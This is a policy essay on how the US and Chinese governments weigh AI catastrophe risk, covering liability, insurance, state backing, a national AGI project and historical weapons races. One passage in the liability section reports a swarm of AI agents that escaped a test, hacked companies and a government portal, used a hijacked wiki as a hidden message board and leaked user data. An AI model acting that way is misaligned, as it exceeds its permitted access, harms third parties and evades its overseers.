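Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result, as Bessent described it on television, was an agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted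 Xi as calling for the two countries to keep AI under human control. It also reported Bessent's statement that Washington would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

At the same summit, Trump called AI almost entirely positive and promised to oppose any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Neither he nor Xi has offered to limit what his own country's developers train, so their positions are closer than they sound. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks, which is what the rule would predict for a leader with a low q. Chan thought an AI arms-control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

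### Controls in China

China already requires the kind of pre-release check that Trump ruled out. Since August 2023, companies offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk they should test for, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values".

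The rules exempt systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the Chinese public. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without registering anything. The exemption fits the focus on social order that Guo and Zhang found in Chinese policy.

Beijing also restricts what leaves the country. The authorities have advised AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, which keeps knowledge and negotiating power at home. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, complied with export rules. Such controls can slow a developer down by depriving it of foreign money, customers and staff, but they serve China's position more than safety. They also make it harder for Chinese and American safety researchers to meet.

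The Chinese government could probably stop a domestic developer faster than Washington could, because it already controls the public release of models and no court is likely to overrule it. There is no well-known public case of the government stopping a developer for fear of losing control of a model.

### A single national project

A government could go further and merge several developers into one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar in *Situational Awareness* (2024), partly because he thought private companies couldn't protect their models from Chinese spies.

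Safety is another reason to merge. A single project would remove the unilateralist's curse among American developers and stop them from cutting corners to beat each other. With R at 10 and the usual V of 10, D of 100 and s of 1, an American company that puts q at 0.9 because of its domestic competitors has a threshold of 0.34. A merged project that had only a distant Chinese rival to worry about, with q at 0.3, would have a threshold of 0.84.

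Beijing's reaction could undo most of that. If it answered with a project of its own and q rose to 0.8, the American threshold would fall to 0.53. If the new contest also convinced Washington that defeat would be catastrophic, with R at 50, the threshold would fall to 0.29, lower than before the merger. Officials would be more likely to bring this about if they presented the project as a way to win than if they presented it as a way to test carefully.

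Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought it very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They expected one project to be easier to guard than several but also to attract more determined attacks. They were also uncertain how centralising would affect the race with China.

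The decision rule has no term for the concentration of power. It counts a safe outcome as a gain, but a system that perfectly obeyed a few officials could be safe in that sense and still leave everyone else worse off. The Pentagon dispute shows why having several developers matters. Anthropic could refuse two uses of Claude, take the government to court and keep most of its customers. The managers of a national laboratory couldn't do that, and staff with security clearances would find it far harder to resign and warn the public as Coxon did.

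Defenders of a central project can reply that private companies also concentrate power, with less democratic control, and that competition between them didn't stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted. By May 2026 it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use AI in its classified systems. This is a serious point about military use, but it is weaker against the wider worry about concentrated power, because a government that controls the only advanced system leaves no competitor to turn to and no company that could overrule it.

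Officials can get some of the benefits without a merger. They could help all the leading developers protect their models from theft and require each to pass the same published tests. A veto over several companies would give the country one final check on dangerous releases while leaving the companies able to criticise it. The June review could develop into such a system if Congress gave it legal force and the administration published its standards.

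## Who pays if advanced AI goes wrong, and who is thought to pay

In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents got out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also broke into an Australian government portal, took over a German wiki to use as a hidden message board, and leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, lists these incidents. It is fairly easy to say who suffered from them, but harder to say who has to pay, and harder still to know whose losses decision-makers consider when they approve such a test.

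A developer may count a share, s, of the loss because it expects to pay for some of it or because its managers care about the people harmed. State backing can change both the expected payment and the managers' concern, and not always in the same direction.

### What a company can lose

Most AI developers are companies with limited liability. Their shareholders can lose what they invested, but they don't have to pay the company's debts. The same is true in China, including for state shareholders, so the state investors in DeepSeek could lose no more than their stake.

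A company can lose no more than it owns, which is far less than a catastrophe would cost. American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules. By that measure, an accident that killed a million people would cost over $10 trillion. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, so it could pay less than 9% of that cost, even if it kept its full value after the accident.

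Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages it owes. Suppose a developer's assets are worth 10 (V = 10) and its managers care only about money (K = 0). Its threshold is 0.50 whether the catastrophe costs 100 or 1,000, because it can't lose more than 10 in either case. Raising the damages it legally owes would not make it more careful.

The law on smaller accidents is also unclear. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who is responsible for harm by rogue agents or how careful companies have to be. A model's behaviour depends on both the developer that trained it and the customer that gave it a task, so each can blame the other. LawAI recommends joint and several liability, under which a victim could collect full damages from either. It also recommends limiting powerful developers' use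 of contracts to shift liability costs to their customers.

### What Washington can promise its contractors

The government contractor defence may also protect a company that sells to the US military. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards and the water had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a military supplier doesn't have to pay for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that only the supplier knew about.

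The government contractor defence probably doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot that the Pentagon buys off the shelf, because no official approved its design. It would be much more likely to cover a model built to the Pentagon's specifications. Officials who take more control over a dangerous system could therefore make its developer less liable for the harm it causes. The duty to warn gives companies a reason to disclose known faults, but a company that never looks for faults has nothing to disclose. No well-known case has tested whether the defence covers a frontier AI model.

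Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorise agencies to change contracts for national defence, and agencies have used it to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks. Under such an indemnity, the government pays claims that exceed the contractor's insurance, and the promise needs no fixed limit. It doesn't cover wilful misconduct or bad faith by the company's senior managers, but it can cover their carelessness if they acted in good faith.

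An agency could in principle already give this protection to an AI developer if the contract served national defence and the agency found the risk unusually hazardous. Such a promise would be the clearest case of a state lowering s. None to a frontier developer is publicly known, but contracts can be secret, so outsiders might not find out about one.

### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 helped create a civilian nuclear industry that insurers had been afraid to cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of protection, in which ordinary insurers pay the first $500 million or so, the nuclear industry collectively pays about $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Operators owe nothing above the industry's limit, but the law promises only that Congress will review the accident and do what it decides is necessary.

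A cap like this lowers s, but the industry layer partly offsets this. After a serious accident at any plant, every reactor owner has to contribute, so each has a financial reason to worry about careless operators elsewhere. A similar pool for AI would make Google help pay for OpenAI's accidents, and Google might then want to see OpenAI's safety tests.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes covering AI catastrophes with layers of insurance, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents, and notes that the government could demand security measures, openness and premiums in return. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* uses the same model. The precedent is encouraging but limited. The worst accident at an American commercial nuclear plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million, well within the first layer, so nobody knows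 how the other layers would work.

Japan, by contrast, puts unlimited liability on the operators of nuclear plants. But after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the government lent the operator, Tepco, the money to compensate victims and then took control of the company, because Japan needed Tepco to keep supplying electricity and cleaning up. In China, a 2007 rule caps the operator's liability at 300 million yuan, with up to 800 million yuan more from the state.

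*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that a government that expects to step in anyway might do better to say so in advance and charge for it. Like Kornai's state firms, companies that expect a free rescue take less care. Economists call this moral hazard, and a premium based on risk would reduce it. Sam Altman also seems to expect the government to step in. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in October 2025, he said he thought the government "ends up as the insurer of last resort" because he expects AI's economic impact to be so large. He also said he didn't want it writing OpenAI's insurance policies.

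Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes only, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although other organisations funded the research. Besides providing compensation, his proposal would give a second opinion on p. Suppose a developer with assets of 10 thinks its system is 99% safe, and so expects to lose only 0.1. An insurer that thought the system 90% safe would charge at least 1. The developer's premium would then depend on somebody else's estimate, which is useful when the most optimistic developer is the most likely to go ahead. But insurers sometimes charge too little to win customers, as Trout acknowledges, and none of them could pay for an extinction.

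### Suing a state

If a state runs the developer itself, victims have to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that a state can't be sued without its consent. The United States has consented to many negligence claims, but not to claims over officials' policy choices, combat in wartime or harm that arises in a foreign country. A national AI project run by the Energy Department would raise all of those exceptions. If the project disabled a hospital abroad, the foreign victims would probably have no claim in an American court.

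American courts also treat a company as part of a foreign state if that state directly owns most of its shares. Such a company is immune from lawsuits except in certain cases, mainly those involving commercial dealings with a link to the United States. DeepSeek is far from majority state-owned. A fully state-owned Chinese laboratory could probably be sued over a chatbot it sold to Americans, but suing it over an accident inside its own research programme would be much harder.

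A plaintiff who wins in court may still not be paid. In 2025 a federal judge ordered China to pay Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment early in the Covid pandemic, but Beijing rejected the judgment. An appeals court had already ruled that immunity blocked the state's other claims, including those about the spread of the virus.

### The argument over a "backstop"

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance AI data centres. People quickly attacked the idea online. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her clarification that industrial capacity requires "the private sector and government playing their part". *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government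 guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks promised "no federal bailout for AI" (Tom's Hardware, 2025), and officials told Bloomberg that they were not considering the idea (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

Senator Elizabeth Warren sought firmer assurances in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She pointed out that OpenAI had asked the administration for tax credits, and for grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act. She suspected that the company was deliberately tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that officials would have to rescue it. The letter offers no direct evidence of that intention, but the requests are on record.

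A guarantee on data-centre loans would lower K without paying anyone who was hurt. It would affect s only if it kept a company that owed damages in business. Suppose the developer with assets of 10 expects a 75% chance of a government rescue after an accident. Its expected loss falls to 2.5 and its threshold falls from 0.50 to 0.20. Trout calls the carelessness that comes from expecting a bailout "charity hazard".

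Albergotti (2025) replied in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that no technology company is "too big to fail" in the way that banks are. That was more convincing in 2025 than it is now, because AI companies and their suppliers have borrowed heavily from each other and from outside lenders. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of fourteen deals since 2023 that involved about $650 billion of debt. But he also reports that insuring $100 of debt from CoreWeave, an Nvidia-backed cloud company, now costs about $13 a year, which is more than lenders would pay if they were sure of a government rescue.

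Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, distinguish open bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, from covert ones, such as looser rules and tax relief. They classify a large permitting bill that the Senate passed in November 2026 as covert. Most of what they describe lowers K. Their example that bears on s is the advice about cybersecurity incidents that Trump's AI task force gave federal agencies on 12 November. They say this advice protects AI developers from damages.

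Other accounts support a narrower reading. The task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of leniency to companies that report incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* quotes a spokesperson who said the aim was to help providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, come forward. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg in Arabic, says the aim was to get AI companies to report. Both groups may benefit. All three reports describe leniency from agencies, and none mentions a bar on lawsuits by victims. If more reporting uncovers faults that developers then fix, the measure could raise p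 while lowering s a little.

| Rule | Does it apply to AI developers now? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Yes | Counted loss can't exceed the company's assets |
| Ordinary negligence and product law | Yes, but its reach over autonomous agents is unsettled | s up, as far as assets allow |
| Government contractor defence | Possibly, for systems built to government specifications | s down |
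| Indemnity under Public Law 85-804 | Available for defence contracts; no known use for frontier AI | s down |
| Sovereign immunity | Yes for governments, and often for firms that foreign states own | s down |
| Cap and insurance pool like the nuclear one | No, only proposals | s down above the cap; p up if conditions come with it |
| Federal guarantee for data centres | No; officials ruled it out in 2025 | K down |
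| Strict liability for catastrophes | No, only proposals | s up, as far as assets allow |

### Proposals to change who pays

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Bessent told a House committee in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He complained that the laboratories wanted a waiver in exchange for slowing down. This complaint seems unfair to Dario Amodei, whose essay asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between companies, not for protection from victims' lawsuits. It fits OpenAI better, which had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. The New American, a conservative outlet that opposes the bill, reports in *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm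 Scenarios* that the bill would give large developers a way to avoid liability even for extraordinary harm.

Relying on lawsuits works only if victims can win them. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Its net effect on s would depend on whether the federal duty was stricter than the state laws it replaced. The RISE Act of 2025, whose text is on congress.wiki, would instead give developers conditional immunity for errors. Congress has passed none of these. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech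 Policy Roundup*. This improves the prospects of the bills that favour victims, though Trump could veto them.

Strict liability would make a developer pay even if it had taken reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would apply it to catastrophes caused by frontier models. The common law already applies it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Arnold made a similar recommendation to the Senate for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

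Strict liability would spare victims from having to prove carelessness, but a large enough accident would still bankrupt the company. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging developers for the risk of catastrophe while they can still pay, by awarding extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If an accident that cost 1 had a one-in-ten chance of costing 100, the developer would pay about 10 more. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues that government indemnity with accurate premiums would be better, because it would produce fewer lawsuits and show developers more clearly which risks to reduce. Both proposals depend on estimates of how close an accident came to disaster or how likely a future disaster is, and for AI these would be little better than informed guesses.

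Liability could also weaken the incentive to race, as in Tan's model, but only if it bound Chinese developers as well as American ones.

### Does state backing lower, raise or rename the loss?

Warren on the left and Horowitz on the right both think that taxpayers will end up covering the industry's losses, which would mean that backing lowers s. The rule supports this view for financial losses. A developer that expected to lose 10 and then received a full indemnity would have a threshold of zero. But managers have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe. If they also count 20 because they and their families might die in it, the indemnity can't cover that part, so it lowers the counted loss from 30 to 20 and the threshold from 0.75 to only 0.67. The worry about taxpayers is therefore most serious for accidents that cost billions but leave the courts and the Treasury working.

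The opposite claim is that backing raises s, because a state is responsible for its citizens, while a firm risks only its capital. Suppose each state counts the loss in proportion to its share of the world's population, about 4% for the United States and 17% for China. With V = 10, D = 100, K = 0 and no rival (q = 0), the American threshold is 4/14, or 0.29, and the Chinese threshold is 17/27, or 0.63. If there is a 50% chance that the rival advances and R is 10, the thresholds fall to 0.12 and 0.36.

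China's apparently greater reason to be careful depends on an assumption that no government believes. The calculation sets the death of every American as a loss of 4 for the United States and safe advanced AI as a gain of 10, which makes the gain worth two and a half times the survival of the whole country. If each state's gain were instead a tenth of its own total loss, or 0.4 for the United States and 1.7 for China, both thresholds would be 0.91. The same objection applies to the very low threshold that a population count gave South Korea.

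Population probably matters little. The better argument that a state will be more careful than a firm compares what each decision-maker gains with what it can lose. A company's owners keep much of the profit from success and lose at most their capital in a disaster, whereas a government loses its citizens, its tax base and possibly its power. This ought to make a state more careful, but whether it does depends on its officials. A president who leaves office in two years can take credit for leading while a successor deals with any accident, and a minister whose career depends on beating the rival may think about little else.

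The third possibility is that backing leads officials to see the rival's victory as the disaster to avoid, even if they care about their citizens as much as before. In the earlier example of officials with a veto, raising R from 10 to 50 lowered their threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 with no change in s. Horowitz similarly argues that the need to beat China has become a reason to treat every financing problem as a national-security emergency.

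Statements by American leaders offer some evidence for this. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, reports that Trump dismissed warnings of doom and put technological dominance over China first. He has also written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Pringle notes. However, Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes another of his posts, calling the idea that AI will destroy the world a "Hoax". Someone who sincerely believes that puts p close to 1, and would go ahead even if he counted every death on Earth. Trump's posts are better evidence about his p than about his s, and we can't tell from them whether he stopped thinking about catastrophe because of the contest with China or never believed in it.

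Trump's Treasury secretary, Bessent, talks differently. He has discussed a 10% chance of an "extinction-level event" as something the laboratories might really cause, and has said that shielding them would be bad for the American people. JawaPos' *Trump Tak Beri Perlindungan Hukum Pengembang AI* (2026) reports that, after about twelve hours of talks with China's vice-premier He Lifeng, Bessent said he wanted the two countries to agree on the most important dangers of AI, including uncontrolled agents. If he worried only about China winning, he would have no reason to raise these shared dangers with the Chinese. But he also told the laboratories that they could slow down any time they wanted, which leaves the decision to people whose losses are limited.

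### Evidence of what people believe

No well-known survey asks officials in Washington or Beijing who would bear the loss from an AI catastrophe, or how much weight they give to deaths abroad. Surveys of AI researchers ask how likely a disaster is, and polls on competition with China ask about the AI race.

In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of American voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. The poll doesn't show whose losses voters think their government takes into account, because someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about extinction could both give that answer.

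The closest evidence on how voters weigh foreign deaths comes from research on nuclear war. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described an imaginary war with Iran to a sample of Americans. About 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to avoid an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. This suggests that many voters wouldn't punish a government for giving very little weight to foreign lives, at least the lives of an enemy in wartime. The survey doesn't show how they would treat a catastrophe that killed Americans too.

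The evidence for China is mostly official speeches. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence if the brakes don't work. This sounds like concern about the probability of a disaster, though he was speaking to foreign leaders. Chinese officials have said very little in public about who would compensate the victims of an AI disaster, inside China or outside it.

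### People without a say

About four fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Some live in countries with their own AI developers, such as France or the UAE, but most don't. All of them would share in a catastrophe, but they have no vote over the decisions that might cause it. Even if the US and Chinese governments fully counted the harm to their own citizens, 79% of the loss would be missing from both governments' calculations.

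A safe system could also bring these people new medicines and cheaper expertise, and those in poor countries might want it sooner than a cautious American would. But they get no chance to accept or refuse the risk, and the Australian officials whose portal OpenAI's agents entered had no part in the decision to run the test.

International law has dealt with a similar problem in spaceflight. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for damage the object causes on the ground in another country, whether or not the state was at fault. This also covers private launches from its territory. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

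No such treaty exists for AI. One would raise s for both governments by making them pay for harm to foreigners, and it would give them a reason to supervise private developers, whose accidents they would have to cover. But it would be much harder to apply, because investigators can trace a fallen satellite to its owner more easily than a computer attack by software agents. The countries best placed to ask for a treaty are those the leading developers depend on, such as the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan, which makes most of those chips. Most of the countries that would share the harm lack that bargaining power.

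## What states did in earlier races for dangerous weapons

Governments have faced similar choices before, about weapons that could kill their own citizens as well as an enemy's. Many of the officials involved wrote down what they feared, and historians can now compare those papers with what the other side was doing. This helps to test whether fear of a rival lowers a state's threshold for proceeding, and whether the threshold rises again when the fear proves wrong. A weapon that works as designed can still cause disaster if someone uses it, so in these cases p has to cover the chance of avoiding both accidents and use.

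### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and many of the project's scientists joined because they thought Germany might build a bomb first. In the rule, q was high and R was enormous, because an atomic monopoly might have won the war for Hitler.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the problem to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. According to Nautilus, Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Under the rule, he counted all of D and thought it far worse than R.

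The odds attributed to Compton are disputed. Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces the "three parts in a million" to her article, but Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, called ignition "simply impossible". Probably no one worked out a probability.

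Buck's figure would mean a threshold of 0.999997. With no rival and no cost, the rule's highest acceptable chance of disaster is V/(V + sD), so Compton would have been treating the loss as about 333,000 times as large as the gain. In 1946, a year after the first test, three of the project's scientists wrote up the physics. They found that heated air would always lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it, but recommended further work. Ignition had become a joke by the time of the test. But the length of the flash startled the chemist James Conant, who thought for a moment that ignition had happened, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy.

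Fear of Germany therefore doesn't seem to have made the scientists more willing to risk igniting the atmosphere. They kept calculating until they believed that p was almost exactly 1, high enough to meet nearly any threshold.

Fear of a German bomb faded sooner in Britain than in the United States. British scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to FAS (1994), but they told the Americans little, and the Americans did not accept what they heard. FAS also credits German physicists with playing down the possibility of a bomb to keep it from Hitler. Bernstein and Cassidy call that a self-serving story that the captured Germans made up after hearing about Hiroshima. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission seized German papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the programme had made.

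Joseph Rotblat, whose fear of a German bomb had helped to start the British project, left Los Alamos that December. He had suspected for some time that Germany would fail, but he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't "find a shortcut" (quoted in Underwood 2009, *Joseph Rotblat*). R was so large that even a small q had kept him working. The Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

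*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons Rotblat's colleagues gave for staying on the Manhattan Project. Most often, they said they wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

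The end of the German threat cut q to almost zero, but the project continued because V and K had changed too. Rotblat saw deterring Hitler as the bomb's only benefit. Groves also expected it to be useful against Japan and the Soviet Union, so V was still large for him. The government had already paid for most of the plants that made the bomb's fuel, so it needed to spend only a little more to get the bomb.

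Some officials may never have thought of Germany as the target. In May 1943, the committee overseeing the Manhattan Project discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured a Japanese target. According to IEER's *Always the Target*, the project's scientists did not know this. One of the committee's reasons for preferring Japan was that the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode, so its members still took the German programme seriously.

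### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb debate is a better test because the participants argued explicitly about most of the terms in the rule. The bomb would use an atomic explosion to ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen, and could be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The debate became urgent after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, whom Oppenheimer chaired, whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of success within five years at better than even, but no member supported the effort. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. They thought the danger to mankind, including worldwide radioactivity, outweighed any military advantage. They also thought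 R was small, because if the Soviets built the weapon and used it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs.

The other two members present, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They expected the United States to detect another country's preparations for a test even without inspections. The pledge was meant to lower q, and they could accept being wrong about Soviet intentions because they also thought R was small.

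The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949) records a split among the five commissioners over whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Three advised President Truman against building it for the time being. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted secret talks with Moscow first, and development if those failed. Dean feared that announcing restraint would give the Soviets a monopoly.

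The memorandum also warned that perhaps ten of these bombs could dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere. Sixteen days later, Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, reported that new studies had put the number at many hundreds. The higher number removed one argument for a very large D. The commissioners had themselves requested the studies, so the new estimate seems to reflect better knowledge rather than fear.

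The evidence about the Soviet Union was much thinner. The commissioners thought the Soviets could probably build the bomb in about the same time as the Americans. Strauss went further and wrote that a Soviet effort might be "well along to completion". He based this on what Soviet scientists knew and could do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, told the defence secretary that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable", and that American restraint wouldn't stop others from building it. They concluded that these considerations decisively outweighed possible moral objections, which is close to what securitization theory predicts.

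| Who | Likely view of q | View of R | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | Uncertain (0.5) | Small (10) | 0.77 |
| Joint Chiefs | Nearly certain (0.9) | Very large (50) | 0.15 |

The numbers in the table are invented and are based on the version of the rule in which the rival could also cause the catastrophe, with V = 10, D = 100 and s = 1. They show that people who agreed about the physics could disagree completely about the decision.

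On 31 January 1950, Truman announced that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on the hydrogen bomb, and that this work would go on until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). No such plan followed. That spring, State and Defense Department officials wrote the strategy paper *NSC 68* for the National Security Council. They expected a Soviet lead to greatly increase the risk of an attack and an American lead to let Washington put more pressure on Moscow, so they saw both a large R and a large V.

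In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, found that the United States and the Soviet Union had started high-priority hydrogen bomb programmes at about the same time. The Americans exploded a 10-megaton device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable design three years later. York argued that even if the United States had held off on the superbomb until a smaller Soviet test in 1953, it would have had one by about April 1956, and a large stock of atomic bombs in the meantime. He also thought the American test had probably sped up the Soviet programme by showing that a better design existed.

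Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and gone ahead anyway. If Sakharov and York were both right, the Joint Chiefs had a good estimate of q and the advisory committee had a good estimate of R. In that case, restraint might have failed to stop the Soviets, but it would have done the United States little harm. But York wrote with hindsight, and Truman couldn't know in 1950 how long the Soviets would take.

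### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the first satellite, Sputnik, two months later. In an internal history, the CIA (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy to an estimate from later that year, in which analysts suggested that the Soviet missile programme might be on a "crash" basis.

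American agencies then disagreed widely about how many launchers the Soviets would have. The table combines figures from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
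| Made in 1960, for mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Made in 1960, for mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Made in September 1961, for that year | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Made in September 1961, for mid-1963 | 75–125 | 75–125 | About 250 |

The August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, reported no positively identified operational launch sites outside the test range and relied partly on reasoning about what Soviet planners would want. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the lack of identified sites was evidence and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Historians later put the number of operational launchers at about four, so he was right, and even the 1961 figures were probably too high. The Air Force, which would operate most of America's land-based missiles, gave the highest figures, although this doesn't prove that its analysts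 were insincere.

Photographs from the first spy satellites helped bring about the 1961 correction, but the correction affected policy less than might be expected. That October the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead through 1963, then warned that the Soviets were striving for weapons that would give them an advantage later. By March 1963, a further National Intelligence Estimate (1963) found no evidence that Moscow was trying even to match American numbers of intercontinental weapons. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying 656 more. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have made such a large arsenal unnecessary.

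Estimates of the current threat had fallen, but the officials' decisions depended on q for the years ahead, which photographs could not show. Some of what they feared eventually happened. By the late 1960s the Soviets were building ICBMs quickly, and the American build-up had given them a reason to do so.

Bomber patrols show more directly how much risk the fear made acceptable. From about 1960, the Air Force kept roughly a dozen B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs in the air, so that a surprise missile attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In January 1961 one broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding. The patrols continued after the estimate of the rival was corrected downward, and after another crash in Spain in 1966. They stopped only in 1968, after a B-52 crashed in Greenland.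 The accidents ended the patrols by lowering the estimate of p.

### Soviet biological weapons

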